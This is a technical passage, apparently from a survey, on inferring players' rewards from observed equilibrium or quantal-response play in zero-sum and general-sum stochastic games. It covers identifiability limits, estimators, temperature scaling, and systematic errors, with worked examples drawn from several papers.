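Middle and Y are an equilibrium because 2 is the largest payoff in its column and the smallest in its row. That condition does not involve the payoffs in parentheses. Replacing any of them with 1,000 or −1,000 would leave Middle and Y an equilibrium with a value of 2.

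In a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the condition involves the $m$ payoffs in the observed column and the $n$ payoffs in the observed row. One payoff belongs to both, so the total is $m+n-1$. The number of payoffs left completely free is

$$mn-(m+n-1)=(m-1)(n-1).$$

Here the condition constrains six payoffs and leaves six free. The constraints are also weak, because they only require some payoffs to be at least as large as the observed one and others to be at most as large. In the chasing game, where each side has 25 moves, 576 of the 625 payoffs would be free in every state if the reward could depend on the moves.

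The free payoffs are those for outcomes in which both players depart from the recorded play, and they matter when an opponent makes a mistake. If the minimising player chose W, the maximising player's best reply would be Top, which earns 9 instead of 5. An observer who guessed that payoff wrongly might stay with Middle, or try Bottom and earn only 1.

Players who randomise provide more information. If both players use every action in equilibrium, all of the maximising player's actions must earn the same against the minimising player's strategy $g$, which gives $m-1$ equations. The minimising player's actions give another $n-1$. These equations are independent, so the payoffs keep $(m-1)(n-1)+1$ degrees of freedom. Matching pennies has two, a constant and a scale, while rock-paper-scissors has five. For example, choosing each action a third of the time is an equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors,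 but also of a game in which the maximising player wins 1 when the choices match and loses $\tfrac12$ when they differ.

Even the sign of the scale is unknown in these games, because the conditions are all equations that still hold after every payoff changes sign. Perfect play in matching pennies is therefore the same whether the maximising player wants the coins to match or to differ.

### From one round to many

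In a stochastic game the same conditions apply in each state, but they concern $Q$, which includes the value of what happens next. When the observed players never randomise, a reward makes their play an equilibrium exactly when it has the form

$$R(s,a,b)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')+D(s,a,b).$$

$V$ can be any function, and under the resulting reward it is the value of the observed play from each state. The terms containing $V$ are potential shaping with $\Phi=-V$. The term $D$ is the change in the maximising player's expected total reward if the players take actions $a$ and $b$ once and then return to their recorded policies. $D$ must satisfy the following conditions.

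| Who departs from the recorded action in $s$ | Allowed values of $D(s,a,b)$ |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 0 |
| Only the maximising player | 0 or less |
| Only the minimising player | 0 or more |
| Both players | any number |

Freihaut and Ramponi study the feasible reward set for general-sum games. They correctly extend the two-player equilibrium inequalities of Lin and colleagues to any number of players. For equilibria without randomisation, they also give an explicit formula, which sets the equivalent of $D$ to zero wherever the opponents depart from their recorded actions. This is too strict and contradicts their own stag-hunt example, in which those payoffs are unconstrained. In a zero-sum game, applying the formula to both players would make $D$ zero everywhere, so all policies would be equally good.

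If the reward depends only on the state, the observer can no longer choose $D$ freely, even where both players depart from the record. The chasing game then has 390,625 unknown rewards instead of more than 244 million. The reward is still not identifiable. If both players strictly prefer their recorded action in every state, a small enough change to the reward of any one state leaves those preferences in place, so the observer cannot detect it.

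Restricting rewards to states also helps less when the state records what the players did. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer the goals of interacting animals, assuming that reward depends only on the state reached. They note that if the outcome state records the players' choices, as it can in the prisoner's dilemma, a reward for states can reproduce any reward for actions. They look for a reward compatible with the behaviour and do not claim to recover the true one.

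Another option is to report the whole feasible set, which is useful for studying what the players might do under different rules. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* establishes the fastest possible rates at which an observer can learn this set from data, for both exact and approximate equilibrium play. More data makes the estimate of the set more precise, but doesn't shrink the set to a single reward.

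### How one equilibrium can suggest a different kind of game

Suppose the observer sees both hunters choose stag in the stag hunt described earlier. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the only requirement on the payoffs is that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other stays with stag. They give two examples of such payoffs, with the row hunter's payoff first in each cell.

| First example | Stag | Hare |
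|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

| Second example | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

With the first set of payoffs, stag is always the better choice, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. With the second set, the hunters mainly want to avoid both choosing hare. This creates two new equilibria, in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare. In the real game, the lone stag hunter would get nothing and would do better by switching to hare.

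Such a mistake can cause the largest loss possible in a discounted game, up to a constant factor. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which two players each choose an action once. Both then receive a reward of 1 at every later step if their actions match, and nothing otherwise. After seeing the players coordinate on one action, an observer can infer a reward under which the two ways of failing to coordinate are also equilibria. If new players settle on one of these three equilibria at random, their expected loss is at least $2/(3(1-\gamma))$, or about 6.7 when $\gamma=0.9$.

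Freihaut and Ramponi state this result for any algorithm that picks a non-constant feasible reward, but their proof only shows that a bad feasible reward exists. An algorithm could avoid that reward by choosing one under which the observed equilibrium is unique, and they suggest designing such an algorithm. They also consider accepting only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the true game. The observer would then need to know all of them, and computing even one is intractable in general-sum games. Fu and colleagues had already noticed the limits of learning from a single equilibrium, but for particular rewards rather than the whole feasible set.

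### What zero-sum structure removes

A zero-sum game has one table of payoffs instead of two, so what the observer learns about one player also constrains the other's reward. When each player has two actions, one observed equilibrium leaves four of the eight payoffs free in a general-sum game, but only one of four in a zero-sum game.

The zero-sum structure also makes it easy to rule out unwanted equilibria. Suppose that the observed players never randomise, and that the observer chooses a reward under which either player would do strictly worse by departing alone from the recorded action in any state. Then the observed policies, $f^*$ and $g^*$, form the only equilibrium. If another pair $(f',g')$ were also an equilibrium, then $(f',g^*)$ would be one too, with the same value, because policies from different equilibria of a zero-sum game can be combined. So $f'$ would do as well against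 $g^*$ as $f^*$ does. But any departure from $f^*$ does strictly worse against $g^*$, so $f'$ must equal $f^*$. The same argument shows that $g'$ equals $g^*$.

The observed pair is therefore the only equilibrium, no matter how badly the observer guessed the free payoffs. This argument fails in the stag hunt because its equilibria can't be combined in this way.

The problem returns when the inferred payoffs make two policies tie. In the game with Middle and Y, suppose the observer infers payoffs of 9, 5, 2 and 6 for Top instead of 9, 0, 1 and 6. Under the inferred payoffs, Top guarantees 2, as Middle does, so it is also an equilibrium policy. In the real game Top guarantees only 0, because the minimising player can reply with X. Ng and Russell's preference for rewards that make the observed choices clearly better than the alternatives helps because it avoids such ties where possible.

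A unique equilibrium protects a new player in the original game, but it doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is correct. If the rules change or an opponent plays badly, the best response may depend on payoffs that the observed equilibrium doesn't determine.

### Reward or irrationality?

All of these limits apply to players at an equilibrium. Inferring the reward is much harder when the players may be irrational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it.

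They describe a person as a combination of a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. A rational planner turns each reward into the best policy for it, while other planners make mistakes. The observer sees the policy but neither the reward nor the planner. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into the observed policy. If someone pursues a reward $R$ perfectly, for example, the following explanations all fit:

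- a rational planner with the reward $R$;
- a planner that always does as badly as possible, with the reward $-R$;
- a planner that follows fixed habits and ignores its reward, which could be anything;
- a rational planner with a reward for taking exactly the observed actions.

The explanation with $-R$ has a direct counterpart in zero-sum games. Changing the sign of the reward changes the sign of every value:

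$$v(f,g;-R)=-v(f,g;R).$$

Equilibrium play under $R$ is also the play of two players who each minimise their own payoff under $-R$. At an equilibrium under $R$, the policy $f^*$ maximises $v(f,g^*;R)$, so it minimises $v(f,g^*;-R)$, the maximising player's payoff under $-R$. The policy $g^*$ minimises $v(f^*,g;R)$, which is the minimising player's payoff under $-R$. In the chasing game, such players would be predators that want to be far from the prey but always approach, and prey that want the predators close but always run.

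Watching the same players in other games can reduce the earlier ambiguities. If a rule change removed column Y, for example, the players' choices would reveal something about the payoffs in the other columns. But watching other games would not help distinguish $R$ from $-R$, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour under any rules.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered whether the observer could prefer the simplest explanation. The reversed explanation differs from the true one by only two changes of sign, so the two are almost equally simple. The explanation based on habits can also be nearly as simple as the true one. A short program that contains the reward and solves for an equilibrium computes both policies, and a few more lines make it output those policies as fixed habits with a reward of zero. However, these explanations have very different implications for a new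 player. For example, a competent predator trained on the reversed reward would run away from the prey.

Knowing that the game is zero-sum helps a little, because it rules out the explanation that both players want the same reward $R$ and one pursues it while the other works against its own interests. The two players' rewards are opposites, so if the observer knows that one player is competent, and that player's choices show the sign of its reward, the observer also knows what the opponent wants.

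A player's beliefs about the opponent are also unknown. Someone who always shows heads in matching pennies may get extra reward for heads, or may wrongly expect the opponent to show heads too. In a study of foraging animals, Zhang and colleagues resolve this by assuming that each animal's expectations match how the others behaved in the recordings. They then inferred different rewards for leaders and followers. If the animals had misjudged one another, the inferred rewards would partly reflect those errors.

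### Assumptions that can separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that goals can be inferred from behaviour with further assumptions. They argue that these assumptions must be partly normative, meaning that they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that observation cannot supply them.

Fairly weak assumptions rule out the most extreme explanations. Suppose the observer assumes that each player does better against this opponent than a random player would. If that is true under $R$, it is false under $-R$, where both players do worse than random. It is also false under a zero reward, where all policies do equally well. A reward for taking the recorded actions would still satisfy this assumption, so the observer also needs to restrict the form of the reward, for instance to one that depends only on the players' positions. Together, these assumptions still leave many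 possible rewards, and the first does not hold in matching pennies, where equilibrium players do act at random.

An observer can also study the players' mistakes in a game whose reward is known. Gauriot and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues could measure errors in tennis because they assumed that professionals want to win. The observer could then assume that the same people make similar errors in a game whose reward is unknown. With this approach, the observer assumes the players' goals only in the game where there is better evidence for them, such as prize money, but the errors must carry over to the other game. Studies disagree on whether soccer professionals play equilibrium strategies in laboratory games, which suggests that it is uncertain whether errors carry over.

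Most methods instead restrict the mistakes, for instance by assuming a limit on how much the players lose. In the earlier game with up, down, left and right, the players' losses against equilibrium opponents summed to 0.5 under the true payoffs and 1.1 under the reversed ones. An observer who was sure that the sum was below 1 could reject the reversed payoffs, but one who allowed a sum of 1.2 could not. The observer must also fix the scale of the payoffs, because halving the reversed payoffs would reduce the summed losses to 0.55, which is below 1.

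## Does treating mistakes as noise make the reward identifiable?

A limit on the players' total losses does not determine which mistakes they make. Many recent methods make the stronger assumption that players make mistakes with larger losses less often, according to a fixed formula. The observer can then infer how good an action is from how often a player chooses it, so imperfect play can reveal payoffs that perfect play would not. This assumption rules out many of the rewards that fit a Nash equilibrium, but it identifies the reward only if the observer also restricts the form of the payoffs. If the formula is wrong, the observer can get a unique but badly wrong answer.

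### Quantal response equilibrium

The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995. In a QRE, each player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, given how the other player actually behaves. In the usual version, for a one-round zero-sum game with payoffs $Q(a,b)$ to the maximising player, the policies satisfy the logit equations

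$$f(a)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_b g(b)\,Q(a,b)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\sum_b g(b)\,Q(a',b)/\tau\right)},\qquad g(b)=\frac{\exp\left(-\sum_a f(a)\,Q(a,b)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{b'}\exp\left(-\sum_a f(a)\,Q(a,b')/\tau\right)}.$$

The sum inside each exponential is an action's average payoff against the opponent's policy. The temperature $\tau$ sets how noisy play is. If one action's average payoff is higher than another's by 1, a player chooses it about 2.7 times as often at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times as often at a temperature of 0.5.

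*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes two equivalent ways to derive this formula. In one, the player maximises the average payoff plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of randomness that is largest when all actions are equally likely. In the other, the player misjudges each action's payoff by a random amount, drawn afresh each time from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and picks the action that looks best.

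The earlier game with payoffs of 2 and 4 for up and 1 and 0 for down shows the effect of the temperature. Its Nash equilibrium is up and left.

| Temperature | Maximising player chooses up | Minimising player chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 1 | 82.6% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 61.6% | 54.2% |

A zero-sum game has exactly one QRE at each positive temperature, so the observer doesn't have to work out which of several equilibria the players chose.

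### From frequencies to payoffs

The logit equations look hard to invert because each policy depends on the other. But the observer can see both policies. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for action 1 removes the denominators, which leaves

$$\sum_b g(b)\,\big[Q(a,b)-Q(1,b)\big]=\tau\log\frac{f(a)}{f(1)}\quad\text{for } a=2,\dots,m,$$

$$\sum_a f(a)\,\big[Q(a,b)-Q(a,1)\big]=-\tau\log\frac{g(b)}{g(1)}\quad\text{for } b=2,\dots,n.$$

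If the observer knows $\tau$, these are $m+n-2$ linear equations in the unknown payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* bases its whole method on them.

The left-hand sides are the same as in a Nash equilibrium where both players use every action. There the right-hand sides are all zero, because players who mix must be indifferent. Noise replaces the zeros with numbers that measure how much better one action is than another. As long as play is not uniform, the zero reward no longer fits, and neither does the true reward with its sign reversed. (A reversed reward would fit only if the players chose worse actions more often, one of the possibilities that make goals unidentifiable when the observer knows nothing about the players' rationality.)

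The number of equations has not changed, though. A state still has $mn$ payoffs, so $(m-1)(n-1)+1$ degrees of freedom remain, as many as in a fully mixed Nash equilibrium. With 25 moves for each player, a single state gives 48 equations for 625 payoffs.

### Two different games with the same play

Suppose that the maximising player shows heads 60% of the time, that the minimising player shows heads half the time, and that the temperature is 1. The equations are

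$$0.5\,(Q_{11}-Q_{21})+0.5\,(Q_{12}-Q_{22})=\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405,$$

$$0.6\,(Q_{11}-Q_{12})+0.4\,(Q_{21}-Q_{22})=0.$$

Both of the following games satisfy them.

| Bonus game | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Tails | 0 | 0 |

| Guessing game | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2.905 | 0.905 |
| Tails | 0 | 3 |

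In the bonus game, the opponent's choice is irrelevant and heads is always better by 0.405, so the maximising player makes a mistake by showing tails 40% of the time. In the guessing game, each player's best choice depends on the other's, and both must mix at the Nash equilibrium. Showing heads 60% of the time is exactly the maximising player's equilibrium policy, so the only mistake is made by the opponent, who should show heads 41.9% of the time.

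An observer who infers the wrong game will play badly. If the observer infers the bonus game but is playing the guessing game, always showing heads lets a good opponent reply with tails and hold the observer to 0.905, whereas the equilibrium policy guarantees 1.743. If the observer infers the guessing game but is playing the bonus game, mixing 60 to 40 earns 0.243 instead of 0.405.

More observations of the same players would not help, because both games predict the same frequencies. In fact, every payoff table of the form

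$$\begin{pmatrix}0.405&0.405\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+c+k\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

fits, where $c$ and $k$ can be any numbers. The guessing game has $c=1.5$ and $k=1$.

Freihaut and Ramponi explain that this happens in general because payoffs are defined for pairs of actions, while each player's policy covers only that player's own actions. Noisy play therefore reveals only the average reward of an action against the opponent's observed policy. In both the bonus game and the guessing game, heads earns 0.405 more than tails on average against an opponent who mixes evenly. Freihaut and Ramponi show that assuming the game is zero-sum does not remove this limit.

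Noisy play can still exclude some of the misleading rewards that fit a Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi return to the stag hunt, this time with payoffs of 3 to each hunter if both hunt stag, 1 to each if both hunt hare, and 0 otherwise. The noisier hunter has a temperature of 2 and chooses stag 78% of the time, while the other has a temperature of 1 and chooses it 89% of the time. An observer who knows the temperatures, and knows that the two hunters have the same payoffs, gets two equations with two unknowns. Solving them shows that stag is better by 3 when the other hunter chooses stag, and hare is better by 1 when the other chooses hare. This excludes both of the misleading games that fitted the Nash equilibrium. The method works here only because the hunters differ in noisiness. If both had the same temperature and behaved alike, the two equations would be identical.

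### Restricting the payoffs

To get a unique answer in a zero-sum game, the observer has to rule out most payoff tables in advance. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* assumes that the payoffs are a weighted sum of $d$ known features,

$$Q(a,b)=\theta_1\phi_1(a,b)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(a,b),$$

so that only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. The $m+n-2$ equations then take the form $X\theta=\tau y$. The matrix $X$ has one row for each equation and one column for each feature, and $y$ lists the logarithms of the ratios between action probabilities. The weights are unique if and only if $X$ has rank $d$, meaning that no feature's column is a combination of the others. This requires $d\le m+n-2$.

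To see how the condition works, suppose the observer knows that the payoffs consist of a bonus $\theta_1$ for showing heads and a stake $\theta_2$, which the maximising player wins when the coins match and loses when they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the equations become

$$\theta_1+2(2q-1)\,\theta_2=\tau\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad 2(2p-1)\,\theta_2=-\tau\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

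With $p=0.6$, $q=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, the only solution is $\theta_1=0.405$ and $\theta_2=0$, which is the bonus game. The guessing game is no longer possible because its stakes differ between heads and tails. If $p$ had been 0.5, $\theta_2$ would have dropped out of the second equation. With $q$ also at 0.5, it would have dropped out of the first too, and no amount of data could have revealed the stake. Whether the payoffs are identifiable therefore depends on how the players play as well as on the features.

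Freihaut and Ramponi study a different restriction, in which the reward is the sum of one part for each player's action, $R(s,a,b)=R_1(s,a)+R_2(s,b)$. In a one-round game, the logit equations then determine each part up to a constant. For example, $R_1(a)-R_1(a')=\tau\log\big(f(a)/f(a')\big)$, whatever the opponent does. But this restriction rules out any interaction between the players' actions within a state, so it excludes matching pennies and every other one-round game in which a player's best action depends on the opponent's.

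In games with many states, players can still interact through the transitions. The chasing game's reward is separable in this sense, because it depends only on positions and the players interact by changing those positions. However, the values of later states are also unknown in such games. Potential shaping shifts the $Q$ values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so it leaves both noisy policies and equilibria unchanged. Separability alone does not remove this ambiguity.

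### Estimating the weights

The estimator in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* has two steps:

1. Estimate $f$ and $g$ by counting how often each player chose each action.
2. Put these frequencies into $X$ and $y$, and find the weights that make $X\theta$ as close as possible to $\tau y$ by least squares.

Neither step requires solving a game, whereas Wang and Klabjan's method has to find a new equilibrium whenever the reward changes. If the rank condition holds, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sum of squared errors over all the payoffs is at most a constant times

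$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of rounds observed. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data.

If the rank condition fails, least squares has many solutions. The method then returns a confidence set of all weights $\theta$ below a chosen size for which the squared difference between $X\theta$ and $\tau y$ is less than a threshold proportional to $1/N$. With a suitable threshold, the set contains every feasible reward with high probability and converges to the feasible set, not to a single point, as data accumulate. The formula for such a threshold includes the smallest true action probabilities, which an observer would have to estimate or bound.

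The paper tested both cases on simulated one-round games, each played between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times, with 100 repetitions at each sample size. In a game with two features, where one player had four actions and the other had six, the estimated weights and payoffs approached the true ones at about the predicted rate. In another game, with six features and six actions per player, the ten equations were not enough to determine the weights. The estimated weights and payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the QRE computed from them converged to the true QRE. An observer who checked the inferred reward by whether it predicted the players' behaviour would have accepted the wrong payoffs.

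### Games with many states

In a stochastic game, the same equations hold in every state, with $Q(s,a,b)$ now including the value of what happens next. After estimating $Q$, the observer computes the value of each state,

$$V(s)=\sum_{a,b}f(a\mid s)\,g(b\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)+\tau H\big(f(\cdot\mid s)\big)-\tau H\big(g(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, and then subtracts the discounted value of the next state to get the reward:

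$$R(s,a,b)=Q(s,a,b)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s').$$

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* does this for games of fixed length, working backwards from the last step. The reward at a given step is unique if and only if the rank condition holds at that step and all later ones.

States can share features, so evidence from one state helps to determine the payoffs in another. But the features have to describe $Q$, which depends on all future play as well as the immediate reward, so the assumption is a strong one. The method finds a unique reward only if the features cannot represent the shifts produced by potential shaping. A feature with the same value for every pair of actions in a state contributes a column of zeros to $X$, so the rank condition fails.

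Wang and Klabjan restrict the problem in another way, by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. In the chasing game, there would be 48 logit equations in each of 390,625 states, or 18.75 million equations for 390,625 unknown rewards. Many of these equations overlap, so the count does not prove that the reward is identifiable. Noise still adds information about the reward. A small change in one state's reward can leave Nash play unchanged, but under QRE any change in a state's value changes how often players choose moves that lead there, unless the effects cancel.

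The paper's stochastic-game experiment used four states, five actions for each player, six steps and two features. The policy error in the table is the sum of the two players' total variation distances between the QRE under the inferred reward and the true QRE. Each distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between actions to make the two policies match.

| Sample size | Reward error | Policy error |
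|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

In theory, ten times as much data should reduce the error by a factor of about 3.2. The policy error fell by a factor of 2.9, but the reward error fell by a factor of only 1.7. Between 50,000 and 100,000 samples, the reward error fell by 8% instead of the expected 29%. The paper concludes that its method converges to the true reward as data accumulate, but the policy errors support this much better than the reward errors do.

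### When the temperature is unknown

All these calculations require knowing the temperature. The logit equations depend only on the ratio $Q/\tau$, so multiplying the payoffs and the temperature by the same positive number leaves play unchanged. A heads bonus of 0.405 at a temperature of 1 has the same effect as a bonus of 0.81 at a temperature of 2. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that careful players with little at stake therefore look the same as careless players with a lot at stake.

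Its solution is to fix the scale of the reward. It assumes that the weights have a known length, usually $\lVert\theta\rVert=1$. Least squares first gives an estimate $w$ of the ratio $\theta/\tau$, and the observer then computes

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \hat\theta=\hat\tau\,w.$$

In the example with a heads bonus and a matching stake, $w=(0.405,0)$, so the bonus is 1 and the temperature is 2.47. The paper proves that the weights and temperature are jointly identifiable if and only if the rank condition holds and at least one player's policy is not uniform. If both players choose all their actions equally often, the temperature could be anything. The errors in the estimated weights and temperature shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ if every action's probability is above some fixed minimum.

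The paper compared this method with ordinary least squares in random ten-by-ten games with five features, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 samples.

| Temperature used | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimated, with the length of the weights known | 0.124 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 1.045 |

The two large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Halving the temperature halves the estimated weights, which puts them 0.5 away from weights of length 1, and doubling it puts them 1 away. The relative importance of the features is the same in every row. The paper's method does match the correct-temperature estimate without being given the temperature, as the paper says, but it is given the length of the weights, which the other estimates are not. In practice, an observer is unlikely to know either the temperature or the length. In the paper's test with lengths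 wrong by factors from 0.1 to 10, the method still estimated the direction of the weights accurately, but its temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length.

The reward's scale has no effect on Nash play, so for many purposes the observer can ignore it. But the observer needs it to compare the stakes of different pairs of players, or to weigh an inferred reward against a known cost. Borrowing a temperature from other studies gives only a rough estimate of the scale. Wu and colleagues cite laboratory estimates that correspond to temperatures between about 0.06 and 0.25 for payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. If one action is better by 0.1, people choose it over the alternative 83% of the time at the lower temperature and 60% at the higher one.

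Changing the payoffs by a known amount would give better evidence. Suppose the observer adds a prize of 1 for showing heads in the bonus game. If the original bonus is 0.405 and the temperature is 1, the frequency of heads should rise from 60% to 80%. If the original bonus is 0.81 and the temperature is 2, it should rise only to 71%.

Fixing the length is not enough if one player is noisier than the other. In the up-and-left game, the careless experts chose up 90% of the time and left 80% of the time. Under the true payoffs, the logit formula fits the first player at a temperature of 0.73 and the second at 1.23. No single temperature fits both, so an observer who assumed a common one would reject the true payoffs. If the observer instead allows each player a separate, unknown temperature, changing the ratio between the temperatures can change the relative sizes of the inferred payoffs, not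 just their scale.

### How much noise is useful?

If players hardly ever make mistakes, the observer cannot tell how much worse the mistaken actions would be. If they choose almost at random, sampling error hides the small differences in how often they choose each action. Both effects appear in a choice between two actions. Suppose one action is better by 1, and the observer knows the temperature $\tau$ and sees $N = 1{,}000$ choices against an opponent whose policy is also known. The standard error of the estimated difference is roughly $\tau/\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better action.

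| Temperature | Better action chosen | Expected mistakes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 475 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 269 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 119 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 7 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.05 | usually no estimate |

In this example, the estimate is most precise when the player chooses correctly about 92% of the time. In the last row, the observer will probably see no mistakes. If so, the estimated log-ratio is infinite, and the observer learns only that the difference is large compared with the temperature.

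Rare actions cause more trouble in a game, because what an observer can learn about one player's payoffs depends on how often the other player takes each action. If the opponent plays an action 5% of the time, the payoffs against it get only 5% of the weight in the averages the observer can measure. Recovering one of those payoffs means dividing by 0.05, which magnifies every other error. Freihaut and Ramponi's error bound divides by the product of the true and estimated probabilities, which gives a factor of 400 when both are 5%. Their bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16. These are upper limits, and typical errors may be much smaller.

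Wu and colleagues give the strongest case that moderate irrationality helps. They study leader–follower games, in which a leader commits to a policy and the follower sees it before responding according to the logit formula. The leader knows the follower's temperature and wants to learn the follower's payoffs, which need not be opposed to the leader's.

If the leader has $m$ actions, an observer needs only the follower's exact policies in response to $m$ suitably different commitments, however many actions the follower has. The simplest choice is to commit to each action in turn. These policies reveal the differences between the follower's payoffs in every row of the table. With a perfectly rational follower, the number of queries earlier methods needed could grow exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case.

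The leader's advantage comes from combining noisy responses with a choice of which policies to test. Someone who watches a QRE sees each player respond to a single opposing policy and so learns only averages over that policy, while the leader sees responses to several. These responses would distinguish the bonus game from the guessing game. If the opponent visibly committed to heads, the maximising player would show heads 60% of the time in the bonus game and 95% in the guessing game. If the opponent committed to tails, the figures would be 60% and 11%.

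Wu and colleagues also give an example in which an action matters a great deal even though a rational follower would never take it. The follower gets 1 from a good action and 0.9 from a bad one, whatever the leader does.

| Leader's payoff | Follower's bad action | Follower's good action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first action | 100 | 0.9 |
| Leader's second action | −99 | 1.1 |

Against a rational follower, the leader does best with the second action, which earns 1.1. But at a temperature of 0.13, in the middle of the laboratory range, the follower takes the bad action about 32% of the time. The second action then loses the leader about 31 on average, while the first earns about 32. A leader who had seen only perfect play would have no evidence about the follower's payoff from the bad action.

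When the leader sees individual responses instead of whole policies, the number needed for a payoff error of $\eta$ is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{m\,\tau^2\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\eta^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest probability of any response. High temperatures make $\tau^2$ large, and low temperatures make $\rho$ tiny. Simulations with payoffs between 0 and 1 showed both effects: learning was slower with very noisy followers and more erratic with very rational ones. For nearly rational followers, Wu and colleagues added a step that replaces a commitment with a randomised one if the follower nearly always gives the same response. This helped, but the results still worsened as the follower approached perfect rationality. Their comparison of different game sizes used ten million queries per game, and all the followers were simulated. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with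 Bounded Rationality* (2025) studies a similar problem in which the leader and follower choose from continuous ranges of actions.

### A version for neural networks

Counting actions state by state is impractical in large games. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead trains neural networks, using an equilibrium concept related to QRE. The players repeatedly take turns revising their actions with the logit formula, each responding to the other's current action, and the long-run frequencies of the resulting action pairs define the equilibrium. The method fixes the temperature at 1, which also fixes the scale of the reward.

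The joint probability of both players' actions has no simple formula, so the method instead uses the product of each player's action probability given the other's action. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from play generated by the current policies, while the policies learn to imitate the demonstrations. The discriminator contains a reward estimate and a separate shaping term, which is meant to absorb the ambiguity from potential shaping.

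This equilibrium is poorly suited to zero-sum games with simultaneous moves. In matching pennies at a temperature of 1, whichever side the other player shows, the maximising player should match it 88% of the time and the minimising player should avoid matching it 88% of the time. No set of frequencies for the four possible outcomes satisfies both conditions. The paper acknowledges that such conflicts can arise outside cooperative games and cites evidence that the approximation often works well with enough data. It presents the method as a way to handle irrational experts, but the demonstrators in its experiments were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, so they did not have the habits and biases of human players.

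### Mistakes that are not noise

The main objection to all these methods is that real mistakes are often systematic. The logit formula assumes that players misjudge their actions at random, independently each time and without favouring any action. A habit of showing heads, or of choosing the leftmost option on a screen, violates that assumption.

In matching pennies with payoffs of plus and minus 1, the QRE is an even mix at every temperature. If $f$ showed heads more than half the time, $g$ would favour tails. Tails would then be better for $f$ too, so $f$ would show tails more often, which is a contradiction. A player who shows heads 60% of the time therefore cannot be playing a QRE of this game, and an observer who assumes QRE must conclude that the payoffs are different.

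In the example with a heads bonus and a matching stake, suppose the true payoffs are those of matching pennies, so the bonus is 0 and the stake is 1, but one player habitually shows heads 60% of the time. The rank condition holds, and with unlimited data the method returns a bonus of 0.405 and a stake of 0. The observer concludes that the players care only about showing heads. If the observer then always shows heads, an alert opponent can win 1 in every round, whereas copying the biased player would have lost at most 0.2 per round on average.

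The problem remains even if the observer drops the restriction on the payoffs and uses a good prior. Suppose the observer starts from the correct payoffs and moves to the nearest ones that satisfy the logit equations at a temperature of 1. These are 0.97 and −0.57 in the heads row and −1.36 and 0.95 in the tails row. The opponent's choice now changes the payoff 1.5 times as much when the first player shows tails as when that player shows heads. The equilibrium assumption produces the same distortion for the same reason. An observer who plays the equilibrium policy for these payoffs again copies the habit.

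A more flexible noise model would avoid such errors, but the observer could then infer almost nothing about the reward from how often each action is played. Suppose the biased player overestimates the payoff of heads by 10 on six occasions out of ten and underestimates it by 15 on the other four. These errors average zero, and they produce 60% heads whenever the average payoffs of heads and tails differ by less than 10. Nearly all the information that QRE methods extract from mistakes therefore comes from assuming a particular shape for the noise.

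A fixed noise model can be tested when there are more equations than weights. With ten actions on each side and five features, there are 18 equations for five weights, which leaves 13 equations as checks. If no weights come close to satisfying all 18, something is wrong, but the failure doesn't show whether the problem is the features or the noise model. Adding features to improve the fit leaves fewer equations for checking. The example with a bonus and a stake has two equations and two weights, so it leaves none.

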